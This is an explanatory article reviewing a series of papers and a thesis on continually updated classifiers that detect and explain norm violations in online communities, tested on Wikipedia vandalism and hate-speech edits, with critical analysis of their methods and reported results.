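# Thiago Freitas dos Santos's multi-scenario approach to continuously learning norm violations

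## What the system is for and how it would work in a community

*A multi-scenario approach to continuously learn and understand norm violations* is an article by Thiago Freitas dos Santos, Nardine Osman and Marco Schorlemmer, researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona. It appeared in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* in August 2023. They propose a machine-learning framework for online communities with rules about what members may do. The framework detects actions that break a rule, keeps training as members report that they see a case differently, and shows which words led to a decision. They test it on Wikipedia, with vandalism as the forbidden behaviour.

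The work comes out of research on multi-agent systems, in which people and programs interact under shared rules, or norms. A norm violation is an action that a community regards as breaking one of its rules. A normative system is software that monitors members' actions and enforces the norms. "Multi-scenario" means that the framework handles two forms of data. The first is feature data (the papers call it tabular data), which describes each action with a fixed list of measurements, such as the number of profane words in it. The second is the text itself. Feature data suits fraud and fake reviews, which often show up in measurable patterns of behaviour, while detecting hate speech and fake news usually requires reading the words.

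### Why a fixed classifier fails

A classifier is a program that learns to sort items into classes from examples that people have labelled. For a community norm, the examples are past actions and the classes are "acceptable" and "violation". Once in use, the classifier keeps applying the labellers' judgement as it was when they labelled those actions.

Freitas dos Santos and colleagues argue that earlier detectors for Wikipedia, Reddit and programmers' forums worked this way and could not adapt to a community whose members disagree about a norm or change their minds. Their main example is a racial slur. A community with few Black members might label every use of it as hate speech. If more Black members join and greet one another with the word, some uses are no longer violations, but a fixed classifier would keep flagging them all. They also give a less charged example, the response time that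 members find acceptable.

When a norm seems to have changed, one remedy is to retrain the classifier from scratch. That requires keeping every past action, which is costly and can conflict with data-protection rules, and the old labels still reflect the old view. The framework instead updates the existing classifier with recent examples and then discards them. It tries to follow the community view, meaning what members currently count as a violation, as shown by the labels they give to actions.

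The system handles change better than disagreement among members. In the basic task, each training example has one label, violation or not. If half the members would call an edit vandalism and the other half a harmless joke, the classifier must still give everyone the same answer, which will depend on who sends feedback.

### From a single trained model to continual updating

The first version, from April 2021, used logistic model trees (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2021, *Learning for Detecting Norm Violation in Online Communities*). Such a tree puts an edit through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features. At the end of each branch, a small statistical formula weighs the features and gives the probability of a violation. People can read the result, so the system could show a violator which features counted against the edit. The authors suggested retraining on members' feedback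 but left it to future work.

A year later, in *Ensemble and Incremental Learning for Norm Violation Detection* (2022), Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer replaced the tree with a group of neural networks that vote, and updated them as new edits and feedback arrived. This version still handled only feature data. The 2023 article added text, a division of hate speech into six classes, and scores for the words that influenced a decision. *Cross-community Adapter Learning (CAL) to Understand the Evolving Meanings of Norm Violation*, also published in 2023, used data from other communities to help a community with few examples of its own.

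### The loop, step by step

The 2023 article describes how a community would run the framework, but in the experiments the classifiers trained on stored Wikipedia edits and the researchers simulated the feedback.

The framework gathers labelled actions into blocks. It can start classifying once it has trained on the first block, and it continues to train after that. The normative system monitors each new action and either computes the features the community has chosen or cleans the text, which can mean correcting misspellings, repairing grammar and removing everything except letters and digits. How much to clean depends on the norm. People trying to get a slur past a filter often replace a letter with a digit, so restoring the usual spelling helps detect hate speech. For a norm about writing style, the odd characters are part of the evidence, so removing them makes violations harder to detect.

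The classifier then labels the action a violation or acceptable. If it labels the action a violation, the system rejects it before other members see it, notifies its author, and lists the features or words that led to that label. The author can object. If it labels the action acceptable, the system publishes it, and members can still report it. Feedback in both cases is used for further training.

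Suppose that someone without an account adds a line in all capitals, with two profane words, to an article on asteroids. The classifier receives the edit as a row of numbers recording two profane words, 100% capitals, no account and an empty comment field. If it flags the edit, the line never appears, and its author gets a notice citing the profanity and the capitals. If the author objects, perhaps because the line was a song title that belonged there, the edit can enter the next round of training with the label "acceptable". If the classifier lets the edit through, the line appears in the article. When a reader reports it, the edit enters training with the label "violation".

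These two corrections are not equally likely. Anyone who reads the article can report a violation that the classifier missed, but only the person who wrote a blocked edit knows it existed. Some will object, but others, especially newcomers, will simply leave. Members may therefore correct wrongful blocks less often than missed violations, and a classifier trained on this feedback could become stricter than the members are. The risk is greatest when a norm relaxes. In the example of the slur, the system would block the friendly greetings from the start, and the other members would never see the uses that might change their minds.

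In 2021 Freitas dos Santos and colleagues partly remedied this by having the system log blocked edits, so that other members could flag wrong decisions. The 2023 article does not mention such a log in its description of the loop. The experiments cannot show how much this matters, because their simulated feedback supplies every label needed to reclassify a group of vandalism edits as acceptable. Corrections of that kind would be the hardest to collect from members.

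In the longer term, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues plan to add a deliberation stage. Members other than an edit's author would see the reasons for a decision, argue about them and agree on what the norm forbids, and their conclusions would update the classifier. The researchers want people to stay in control of what their norms mean, and they present the stage mainly as a way of reaching agreement. It would also narrow the feedback gap, since members can hardly debate a blocked edit without seeing it. The researchers did not build this stage, and Freitas dos Santos's later doctoral thesis, *A Multi-Scenario Approach to Continuously Learn and Understand the Evolution of Norm Violations* (2024), presents three learning frameworks and a user study but no deliberation stage.

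### The Wikipedia data

Potthast, Stein and Holfeld describe the source of the edits in *Overview of the 1st International Competition on Wikipedia Vandalism Detection* (2010). They sampled 32,452 edits from one week of Wikipedia's logs and recruited 753 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to label them. At least three people reviewed each edit, and 2,391 edits were labelled as vandalism. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues used a slightly different version with 32,439 edits, of which 2,394 (about 7%) are vandalism. Their 2023 article credits the labelling to Wikipedia, but the "community view" in these data is strictly the view of hired workers who did not need to have edited an article.

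With more than twelve acceptable edits for every violation, the data show strong class imbalance, meaning that one kind of example greatly outnumbers the other. A classifier that passed every edit would be right 93% of the time and catch no vandalism at all. Overall accuracy is thus a poor guide, and two other measures do the work:

- recall = violations caught ÷ all true violations
- precision = violations caught ÷ all edits flagged as violations

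Recall can also be computed for the acceptable edits, as the share of them that the classifier rightly lets through.

The logistic model trees of 2021 reached a recall of 63.8% and a precision of 78.1% on vandalism. At those rates, they would catch about 1,530 violations across the whole collection, miss about 870 and block about 430 acceptable edits. Any reader could spot the missed violations, but without a log, only the people who wrote the blocked edits could see them.

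A community that is more concerned about wrongful blocks than missed vandalism can set its detector to flag only the clearest cases. Potthast and colleagues found that the winning detector in their competition could catch 20% of the vandalism with almost perfect precision, which they considered enough for it to run without constant human checking. In 2022 and 2023, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues used recall as their measure, so readers have to work out the precision themselves.

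For the feature data, the 2021 paper sorts 61 features into a taxonomy. The features come from West and Lee, who built 65 for a later round of the same competition and described them in *Multilingual Vandalism Detection using Language-Independent & Ex Post Facto Evidence* (2011). The examples below follow their definitions.

| What the feature measures | When its value is available |
|---|---|
| Offensive words added or removed | On submission |
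| Share of the added text in capitals | On submission |
| Longest run of a single repeated character | On submission |
| Whether the editor is anonymous | On submission |
| Time since the editor's first edit | On submission |
| Length of the comment left with the edit | On submission |
| Whether someone later restored the previous version | Only afterwards |
| Trust score based on whether the text survives later edits | Only afterwards |

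The last two rows are awkward for the loop. Both have close counterparts in the 2021 taxonomy, HASH_REVERTED and WT_DELAYED. West and Lee found that features of this kind were very strong signs of vandalism, as one would expect, since whoever undid the edit had already judged it. They also pointed out that such features are useless for gatekeeping. A system that decides before publication cannot know whether anyone will undo the edit, so results on stored edits may overstate its performance. The effect need not be large. When West and Lee added the later evidence for English edits, the area under their precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.773 to 0.801.

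The plan to explain violations to members also doesn't match the task of detecting vandalism. Potthast and colleagues define that task as deciding whether someone made an edit in bad faith, whereas Freitas dos Santos and colleagues, in 2022, assumed that members break norms unintentionally. The plan depends on that assumption, because reasons help a member who did not know the rule. They could also help a vandal find a spelling that avoids detection, though West and Lee suspected that most vandals have too little at stake to bother.

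### Two kinds of change

The papers call a change in the data, or in the label that a given action should receive, concept drift. Let X stand for the description of an action and y for its label, 1 for a violation and 0 for an acceptable action. P_t(X, y) is the probability, at time t, of meeting an action with that description and that label. Drift has occurred between an earlier time u and time t if

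P_t(X, y) ≠ P_u(X, y).

This definition covers different kinds of change. Suppose a community has 1,000 edits in a month, 70 of them insults that everyone counts as violations. If the next month has 140 insults in 1,000 edits, the share of violations, p(y = 1), doubles from 7% to 14%, even though members still judge insults the same way. If the insults instead stay at 70, but members decide that 30 of them, all friendly teasing of one recognisable type, are fine, then the probability of the label "violation" given the description, p(y = 1 | X), drops from 1 to 0 for edits of that type. In this second case the norm itself has changed. Researchers call this real concept drift, and Freitas dos Santos and colleagues are interested in this kind.

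In the second case the share of violations also falls, from 7% to 4%, so a simple count would give some sign of the change. But if members had also begun that month to object to 30 advertisements they used to tolerate, the total would still be 70, and the change in the norm would show only in new labels on particular edits.

The Wikipedia collection has no such fresh labels. Its edits span a single week, and each has a single final label. To study a change in the norm, the researchers had to create one by switching labels themselves.

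## Learning from measured features and following a change in the norm

Freitas dos Santos and colleagues offer two ways to update a detector that uses feature data. Mini-batch learning updates the detector with each new block of examples and then discards the block, while online learning updates it after every example. Both methods train an ensemble, the group of neural networks that replaced the tree in 2022. The ensemble labels an edit as a violation if most of its networks do.

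The ensemble is mainly meant to handle class imbalance. The researchers train each network on a selection with about as many violations as acceptable edits, and they use several networks so that few acceptable edits go unused.

### Training on blocks of edits

The mini-batch algorithm waits for a full block, which was 512 edits in the experiments. Write P for the violations in the block, M for the acceptable edits and F for the edits whose labels members have corrected, with |P|, |M| and |F| for the number of each. The algorithm then takes these steps:

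1. It computes the imbalance ratio, |P| ÷ |M|.
2. It computes how many classifiers it needs, |M| ÷ |P|.
3. If that number is above a cap, it duplicates violations and computes the number again.
4. If the imbalance ratio has dropped by more than a set fraction since the last recorded change, it works out how many classifiers to add.
5. It duplicates the feedback examples by the ratio |P| ÷ |F|, which makes them about as numerous as the violations.
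6. It builds one training set per classifier. Each set contains |P| acceptable edits that no other set has, all the violations and all the feedback examples.
7. It trains each classifier on its own set and discards the block.

If a block has 38 violations and 474 acceptable edits, and there is no feedback yet, the imbalance ratio is 38 ÷ 474 ≈ 0.080, and 474 ÷ 38 ≈ 12.5, which gives 12 classifiers. Each classifier trains on the same 38 violations and a different set of 38 acceptable edits. Together they use 456 of the 474 acceptable edits, whereas a single network trained on a balanced set would have left out 436.

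Suppose a block has only 18 violations. The ratio drops to 18 ÷ 494 ≈ 0.036, and the algorithm would need about 27 classifiers, each trained on just 36 edits. Copying every violation once raises the number of violations to 36 and lowers the number of classifiers to about 13. In his doctoral thesis, Freitas dos Santos caps the number of classifiers at 12 and bases the number of copies on that cap, so the 18 violations become about 41 rows (494 ÷ 12). The extra rows give violations more weight in training but add no new information about them.

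The pseudocode that Freitas dos Santos and colleagues published in 2022 has an error in step 6. It combines the three groups with the intersection symbol, which keeps only the edits that all three share. No edit in a block is both acceptable and a violation, so every training set would be empty. The accompanying text describes a union, and the thesis uses the union symbol.

Step 5 can also upset the balance that the other steps create. If members have mostly been telling the system that blocked edits were fine, a set with 41 violations would also hold 41 ordinary acceptable edits and about 41 rows of feedback labelled acceptable. Acceptable examples would then outnumber violations by about two to one. This should help the ensemble learn the new view quickly, but it would probably also make the ensemble miss more real violations.

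### Training on one edit at a time

The online algorithm never has a block to look at, which complicates even the preparation of the data. A network learns better if each feature is on a common scale, and scaling requires the feature's average and spread. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of both. For the average, the update is

new mean = old mean + (new value − old mean) ÷ number of edits so far.

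If nine edits averaged 10% capitals and the tenth is all capitals, the mean rises to 10 + 90 ÷ 10 = 19%. A similar running sum tracks the spread. These estimates are less exact than figures computed over a whole block, especially early on.

To balance the classes, the algorithm varies how often it trains on each edit. For every classifier it draws a number from a Poisson distribution, which produces whole numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) scattered around a chosen average, and trains the classifier on the edit that many times. With the sampling rate at 1, as in the experiments, the average is

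desired share of the edit's class ÷ observed share of that class.

The researchers set the desired share of each class at 50%. With violations at 7.4% of the stream, a classifier trains on each violation 0.5 ÷ 0.074 ≈ 6.8 times on average, and on each acceptable edit 0.5 ÷ 0.926 ≈ 0.54 times. Over 1,000 edits, this gives about 500 training steps per class. Each classifier draws its own number of repetitions for each edit, so the classifiers train on different selections. A classifier has a 58% chance of skipping a given acceptable edit but almost never skips a violation. When an edit comes with feedback, the algorithm duplicates it and trains all the classifiers on it again.

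The online method also checks for drift. If the imbalance ratio drops by more than 30%, the algorithm is supposed to raise the desired share of violations. As written, the 2022 pseudocode never does this, because it sets the stored ratio to zero at the start, raises the share only if the stored ratio is above zero, and never changes the stored ratio. The code used in the experiments may well differ.

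### Results with a stable norm

The researchers first tested both methods on the original labels with 10-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Mini-batch learning had higher recall on violations (0.908 against 0.862, p = 0.0058), while online learning had higher recall on acceptable edits (0.930 against 0.897). Mini-batch learning took 4.1 seconds to train on 512 edits, and online learning took 10.4.

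Both methods catch far more vandalism than the logistic model trees of 2021. The papers give no precision, so the figures below are a calculation from the average recalls and the 2,394 violations and 30,045 acceptable edits in the collection:

- Mini-batch: 0.9075 × 2,394 ≈ 2,173 violations caught, and 0.1029 × 30,045 ≈ 3,092 acceptable edits blocked. Precision is 2,173 ÷ 5,265 ≈ 41%.
- Online: 0.8622 × 2,394 ≈ 2,064 violations caught, and 0.0703 × 30,045 ≈ 2,112 acceptable edits blocked. Precision is 2,064 ÷ 4,176 ≈ 49%.

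So with either method, more than half of the blocked edits would be acceptable. Compared with the 2021 trees, which wrongly block about 430 edits, the mini-batch ensemble wrongly blocks roughly four more edits for each additional violation it catches. That ratio is poor for a system that rejects edits before anyone else sees them, though it might suit one that queues suspicious edits for a human to check.

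In the thesis, Freitas dos Santos argues that blocking offensive actions may matter more to a community than avoiding mistakes on ordinary ones. This is reasonable for slurs and threats, but less so for a silly line in an article on asteroids, which the next reader can delete. A community could require more than a simple majority of votes before it blocks an edit. The papers do not test this, but the thesis reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.735 for mini-batch learning before any change in the norm. This area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, so a stricter threshold should give much better precision than 41%, but miss more vandalism.

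### A simulated change in the norm

For the second experiment, the researchers split the collection in half and trained the ensembles on the first half with its original labels. They sorted the 1,197 violations in the second half with k-means, an algorithm that puts items with similar measurements into a chosen number of groups, and obtained groups of 618, 442, 117 and 20 edits. They then relabelled the group of 618 as acceptable, as if the community had decided to tolerate edits of that kind. This left 579 violations among 16,220 edits.

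After training on the second half, mini-batch learning had a recall of 0.865 on the remaining violations, and online learning had 0.779 (p = 0.0371). On the relabelled edits, where recall is the share that the ensemble now lets through, mini-batch learning had 0.871 and online learning had 0.928. At these rates, the mini-batch ensemble would miss 78 of the 579 remaining violations and block 80 of the 618 relabelled edits, while the online ensemble would miss 128 and block 45.

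Freitas dos Santos and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the online method's bias towards the larger class, "acceptable". The relabelling moved edits into that class, so the biased ensemble classifies many of them correctly because of its bias. The same bias would have hurt the online method if the community had become stricter, but the researchers only tested a norm that relaxes.

They advise choosing between the two methods according to the community's needs. Mini-batch learning is more stable, trains faster and catches more vandalism. Online learning can use a correction as soon as it arrives, and the community doesn't have to store and manage blocks. In the drift test, however, its immediate updates did not bring a quick recovery. After the change, its overall recall was more erratic than that of mini-batch learning and stayed lower until the ensembles had processed about 12,000 edits.

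The change also made violations rarer, so wrongful blocks became a larger share of all blocks. On the relabelled half, the same calculation as before gives a precision of about 20% for mini-batch learning and 23% for online learning, meaning that roughly four out of five blocked edits would be acceptable under the new norm.

### How much adaptation the test shows

The ensembles learned the new labels. In the thesis, which repeats the experiment with some changes, recall on the relabelled edits rises from near zero when the change begins to between 0.85 and 0.92 at the end. It remains doubtful how much this resembles following a real community.

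Freitas dos Santos and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they had grouped similar edits to keep the simulated feedback consistent. K-means groups edits by the same measurements that the classifiers use, so the new norm was bound to follow a pattern that the classifiers could detect. Real members might forgive a joke in one article and object to a nearly identical one in another, or they might disagree with one another about both. Freitas dos Santos plans a test in which only some of the edits in a group change their label.

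The thesis also gives figures showing how easy the pattern was to find. In its version of the experiment, the relabelled group has 555 edits. For 97.5% of them, the feature NEXT_COMMENT_VAND was 1, meaning that the next comment concerned vandalism. For 96.7%, HASH_REVERTED showed that someone had restored an earlier version of the article. The simulated community thus decided to accept edits that Wikipedia's editors had undone and complained about. To follow this change, the classifiers mostly had to reverse what they had learned about two strong signals, both available only after an edit was published.

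Removing the relabelled group from the violations took away many of the most obvious cases. The share of violations with the value 1 for NEXT_COMMENT_VAND fell from 59% to 18.8%. The remaining violations were probably harder to recognise, so the drop in recall on violations may be partly due to these harder cases rather than to the change of labels itself.

A comparison with an unchanging model would have helped separate these effects, but the 2023 article has none. A model that stopped learning after the first half would surely fail on the relabelled edits, since it would keep flagging most of them. But it might catch more of the remaining violations than either updated ensemble, and without that figure readers cannot tell whether, or by how much, adaptation made the ensembles worse at detecting those violations.

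This was also an easy test for the drift check, which monitors only the imbalance ratio. Every switched label went from violation to acceptable, so the ratio dropped from 0.080 to 0.037. If members forgave 618 edits and began to object to 618 others, the ratio would stay the same and the check would not react. It would also miss a norm that became stricter, because it detects only a drop in the ratio. With 38 violations expected per block and a threshold of 30%, chance alone would trigger the check in roughly one block out of 30, even if no norm had changed. The ensembles can still adapt in all these cases, because they train on new labels and feedback whether or not the check reacts.

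The 2023 article reports the same mini-batch recall and standard deviation, to four decimal places, for the relabelled edits and for all acceptable edits (0.8708 and 0.0120). This looks odd because the relabelled edits are only 4% of the acceptable ones, and one would expect results on such a small group to vary more from fold to fold. The article does not mention the match, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. In the thesis, recall is 0.854 for the relabelled edits and 0.846 for all acceptable edits, and the standard deviation for the relabelled edits is more than three times as large. The online method still does better on the relabelled edits there, so the main comparison holds.

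### FeDAL, the later version

The third chapter of the thesis develops the two methods into a framework called FeDAL (Feedback-Driven Adaptive Learning). The chapter is also the basis of the 2024 article *Is this a violation?* in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The thesis adds a batch method that keeps all past edits, retrains from scratch whenever new ones arrive, and gives new edits 100 times the weight of old ones. It also repeats the ten-fold test three times, for 30 runs per method.

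Freitas dos Santos also redesigned the online method, which now estimates the class balance from a window of recent labels. The method still trains every classifier on a violation, but it trains only one, chosen in rotation, on an ordinary acceptable edit. If members have corrected an edit to "acceptable", the method trains just over half of the classifiers on it, because that is enough to win a majority vote.

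| | Batch | Mini-batch | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation recall before the change | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.904 |
| Acceptable-edit recall before the change | 0.898 | 0.914 | 0.889 |
| Violation recall after the change | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.807 |
| Acceptable-edit recall after the change | 0.874 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Recall on relabelled edits | 0.869 | 0.854 | 0.921 |
| Area under precision-recall curve, before | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.721 |
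| Area under precision-recall curve, after | 0.669 | 0.572 | 0.537 |

Before the norm changes, the redesigned online method detects the most vandalism, and by the end of training it is also faster than mini-batch learning. Both results reverse those of 2023, so part of the earlier advice applied only to the previous design of online learning. The online method is still weak after the norm changes, when its violation recall falls by about ten points.

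The batch results count against discarding old data. After the norm changes, batch learning matches mini-batch learning on violations, blocks fewer acceptable edits and has a clearly better precision-recall curve. It does worst immediately after the change but recovers by the end. The case for the incremental methods therefore rests more on training time and data protection than on accuracy. Batch training takes longer with every block because the dataset keeps growing, while the training time for the incremental methods stays about constant.

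Freitas dos Santos also tested whether the ensemble helps by replacing it with a single network. With mini-batch learning, this made no significant difference to violation recall before the change (p = 0.53). After the change, the ensemble did significantly better on both violations and acceptable edits, while the single network learned the relabelled edits but lost some of what it had learned earlier. Online learning gained the most from the ensemble, both before and after the change.

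The final comparison was between plain copying of violations and SMOTE, an established alternative that creates artificial examples resembling the real ones. The two performed about the same before the norm changed. Afterwards, copying caught more vandalism, while SMOTE did better on acceptable and relabelled edits, with p-values below 0.0001 in all three comparisons. Some of SMOTE's artificial violations had combinations of features that occur in no violation in the test data, which may explain its lower recall on vandalism. Freitas dos Santos kept plain copying for that reason. Some communities might prefer SMOTE, given how many acceptable edits these ensembles block.

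## Learning from the text of an edit and explaining the decision

The Wikipedia features count the offensive words in an edit but do not record which words they are, so a classifier that uses only these features cannot distinguish a racist insult from ordinary swearing. To make such distinctions, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues train a classifier on the text itself. They take a pre-trained language model, a neural network already trained on large amounts of text, and adjust it to their task. They compare two such models, RoBERTa, which has about 125 million adjustable weights, and DistilBERT, which is faster and has about 66 million.

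### Adjusting a language model block by block

A language model splits an edit into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Its layers then revise each list based on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different numbers in an edit about rivers than in one about loans. A small network on top, the classification head, turns the result into a score for each class.

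For each new block, the algorithm cleans the text and divides the number of violations by the number of acceptable edits. If this ratio is below a set minimum, the algorithm keeps only a fraction of the acceptable edits, equal to the ratio divided by the minimum. It then trains the model on the remaining edits for a set number of passes, calculates scores for the words and discards the block.

The blocks in the main text experiment had 1,024 edits, of which about 21 would be hate speech, so the ratio of hate speech to acceptable edits would be 21 ÷ 1,003 ≈ 0.021. With an assumed minimum ratio of 0.1, the algorithm would keep 21% of the acceptable edits, or about 210, and train on 231 edits.

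The ensemble for feature data was meant to avoid this kind of waste. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues accept it here because a language model already has a good representation of ordinary writing and does not have to learn it from the acceptable edits. Size is probably another reason, since 12 copies of DistilBERT would have almost 800 million weights. The researchers did not test whether several models would do better than one. In their literature review, they mention that Muslim and Purwarianti combined several language models to get steadier results from small datasets, and unsteady results were a problem here too.

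The researchers also ruled out updating the model after every edit, because changing so many weights each time would take too long. DistilBERT needed 143 seconds to train on 1,024 edits, and RoBERTa needed 221. Per edit, DistilBERT took about 17 times as long as the mini-batch ensemble did on feature data. In his thesis, Freitas dos Santos also rules out retraining on all past edits because it would require more computation with every block, although this method worked best on feature data when a norm changed.

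It is unclear how much of the model the training changes. According to the article, only the classification head is adjusted to the task. The thesis repeats this in one place but elsewhere describes updating the full language model. The second description fits the experiments better. The researchers attribute RoBERTa's unsteady results partly to its 125 million trainable weights, and a model's size would be a weaker argument against frequent updates if each update changed only a small head.

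### Naming the kind of violation

A second algorithm sorts hate speech into classes. An edit can belong to several classes at once, so the model has a separate yes-or-no output for each class.

Some classes are rare, so the algorithm duplicates a class's edits when a block has fewer than a set minimum of them. For example, a block of 256 hate-speech edits, the size used in the experiment, would have about 13 racist ones. With a minimum of 25, the algorithm would copy each of them once, making 26.

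The community has to list its classes before anyone builds the model, because the number of outputs is fixed. If members later wanted a separate class for religious insults, they could not add one to this model. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### The hate-speech edits

Hired workers labelled the edits in the Wikipedia collection only as vandalism or not. One of the article's authors, whom the thesis identifies as Freitas dos Santos, then went through the vandalism and found 639 edits containing hate speech, which he sorted into six classes. These edits have 768 class labels in total, so some belong to more than one class.

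No second person labelled the edits, so we don't know how often another reader would have agreed with the labels. Freitas dos Santos replies that his labels stand for one possible community's view and that the system would learn from whatever labels a community supplied. This is a fair defence of the learning method, but the word scores described below still reflect one researcher's idea of hate speech.

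The text experiments use these 639 edits and the 30,045 acceptable ones. They leave out the other 1,755 vandalism edits, so the models never had to separate hate speech from the nonsense, deleted paragraphs and silly jokes that a live system would also receive.

While labelling, Freitas dos Santos also corrected misspelled insults by hand. A live system would have to correct the spelling before anyone knew whether the edit was hate speech, so his corrections probably removed some of the hardest cases from the test.

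The models also process at most 64 words of each edit. The article says that longer edits were padded, but padding is for short texts, so the researchers presumably cut the long ones. This would remove an insult near the end of a long edit. Most edits were short enough for this not to matter, and both models can process up to 512 words.

### Separating hate speech from acceptable edits

The researchers tested the models with 2x5-fold cross-validation (two full rounds with the data split into five parts). Freitas dos Santos's thesis gives different figures for the same test. As with the feature data, the precision figures are calculated from the average recalls.

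| | DistilBERT, 2023 | RoBERTa, 2023 | DistilBERT, thesis | RoBERTa, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on hate speech | 0.922 | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.881 |
| Recall on acceptable edits | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| Precision (calculated) | 78% | 66% | 75% | 77% |
| Training time per 1,024 edits | 143 s | 221 s | 90 s | 184 s |

In 2023, DistilBERT correctly flagged about 589 of the 639 hate-speech edits (92.21%) and wrongly flagged about 162 of the 30,045 acceptable ones (0.54%), so its precision was 589 ÷ 751 ≈ 78%. RoBERTa correctly flagged about 559 and wrongly flagged about 282.

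The difference in recall on hate speech is not significant in the 2023 article (p = 0.625) but is significant in the thesis (p = 0.0412), although it grew only from 4.8 to 5.3 percentage points. RoBERTa's results varied much less in the thesis, with a standard deviation of 0.059 instead of 0.129, which makes a difference of that size easier to detect.

The precision figures are less stable because even a tiny change in recall on the acceptable edits, half a percent of which is 150 edits, changes them a great deal. RoBERTa's precision goes from well below DistilBERT's to slightly above it. The thesis also reports a larger area under the precision-recall curve for DistilBERT (0.945 against 0.915, p = 0.0020). DistilBERT also trains faster in both versions, so it is the better choice for this task.

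The language models had an easier job than the feature-data ensembles, which had to find every kind of vandalism. This matters when comparing their precision, which looks far higher than that of the ensembles, at least half of whose blocks were wrong. If DistilBERT also flagged one in five of the 1,755 edits that the test left out, the 351 extra flags would lower its precision for hate speech to about 53%. Blocking those edits would still be right under a norm against vandalism, but the editors would get notices about hate speech they had not written.

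### Results for the six classes

For the second task, the researchers trained and tested the models only on the 639 hate-speech edits. The table shows recall for each class.

| Class | Edits | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment | 233 | 0.813 | 0.837 | 0.357 |
| Insults and ableism | 212 | 0.755 | 0.780 | 0.432 |
| Swearing | 126 | 0.818 | 0.748 | 0.113 |
| Attacks on LGBTQIA+ people | 109 | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.406 |
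| Misogyny | 56 | 0.581 | 0.724 | 0.041 |
| Racism | 32 | 0.752 | 0.629 | 0.063 |

The figures for racism are very uncertain. The 32 edits are split into five parts, so each test has only six or seven edits, and a single edit changes recall by about 15 percentage points. If a model's true recall were 75%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.17 between tests of that size, which is close to DistilBERT's 0.16.

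Misogyny is the only class with a significant difference, but the evidence is weak. Each test has about 11 misogynistic edits, so RoBERTa's lead of 14 points amounts to between one and two edits per test. The researchers also made six comparisons. If the models were equally good at every class and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). A common correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.0083, well below the p-value of 0.0407 for misogyny.

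These recalls also apply only to edits already known to be hate speech. In practice, the first model would have to flag an edit before the second could classify it. If the two models' errors were independent, DistilBERT would both flag and correctly classify only about 54% of misogynistic edits (0.922 × 0.581).

### No test of a changing norm

The researchers did not repeat the changing-norm test on text because they had too few examples of hate speech. For the test on feature data, they had relabelled 618 violations, almost as many as the whole text collection contains. The text results therefore show that a language model can learn a stable norm from successive blocks, but not whether it can adapt when members change their minds.

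The feature-data methods duplicate edits whose labels members have corrected, but the published text algorithms do not. If members report that a blocked greeting was fine, the algorithm treats it as one more acceptable edit and may drop it before training. In the example with a minimum of 0.1, the chance of losing the edit this way is nearly 80%. A community that used this method would need to protect corrected edits from being dropped.

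### How integrated gradients scores a word

To show a member which words led to a decision, the framework uses integrated gradients, a method that scores how much each word contributed to a model's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Simply taking the gradient for each word in the finished edit can fail when the model is already certain that the edit is a violation. A slight change to the worst word may not change the output, so that word would get a score of zero.

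Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a blank input, called the baseline, and moving gradually to the real edit. It averages the gradients along the way. Let F be the model's output, x the edit, x′ the baseline and i one of the input numbers. The score is

score of i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the edit. For text, the baseline is a list of zeros in place of each word. A word's score is the total for all the numbers that represent it.

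Computers approximate the integral with a sum over m points:

score of i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1 to m.

In an invented example, a community objects to purple bananas. The variables b and p represent the words "banana" and "purple", each running from 0 (blank) to 1 (present), and the model's output is F = 0.2b + 0.6bp. "Purple" alone gives 0, "banana" alone gives 0.2, and the two together give 0.8. On the path from blank to full text, b and p both equal α, which rises from 0 to 1. Along this path, the gradient for "banana" is 0.2 + 0.6α, which averages 0.5, and the gradient for "purple" is 0.6α, which averages 0.3.

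The two scores add up to 0.8, exactly the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that this always holds for the exact integral, so the total can be used to check the approximation. With four points, the scores are 0.575 and 0.375, and their total of 0.95 is too high. With 20 points, the total is 0.83. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5%.

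A member could misread the scores in this example. "Purple" scores 0.3, but deleting it would lower the output by 0.6, from 0.8 to 0.2, because the method divides the joint effect between the two words. A member whose edit was blocked therefore cannot tell from a word's score how much the output would change if the word were removed.

Other methods divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley-Shubik method from economics gives half to each. They call the choice between them somewhat subjective, but argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients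 Attribution Method*, report that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four new sets of conditions that uniquely identify the method.

Freitas dos Santos and colleagues calculated their scores with the software library Transformers Interpret. Its page on the Python software repository PyPI gives an example from a model that classifies text as positive or negative. In "I love you, I like you", the word "love" scores 0.78 and the first "I" scores 0.28. In the Wikipedia experiments, the display shades words green if they raised the score for a class and red if they lowered it.

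### Adding up the scores

To see which words a model associates with a class in general, the researchers add up each word's scores over all its occurrences in the 639 hate-speech edits:

total for a word = score in occurrence 1 + score in occurrence 2 + … + score in occurrence k.

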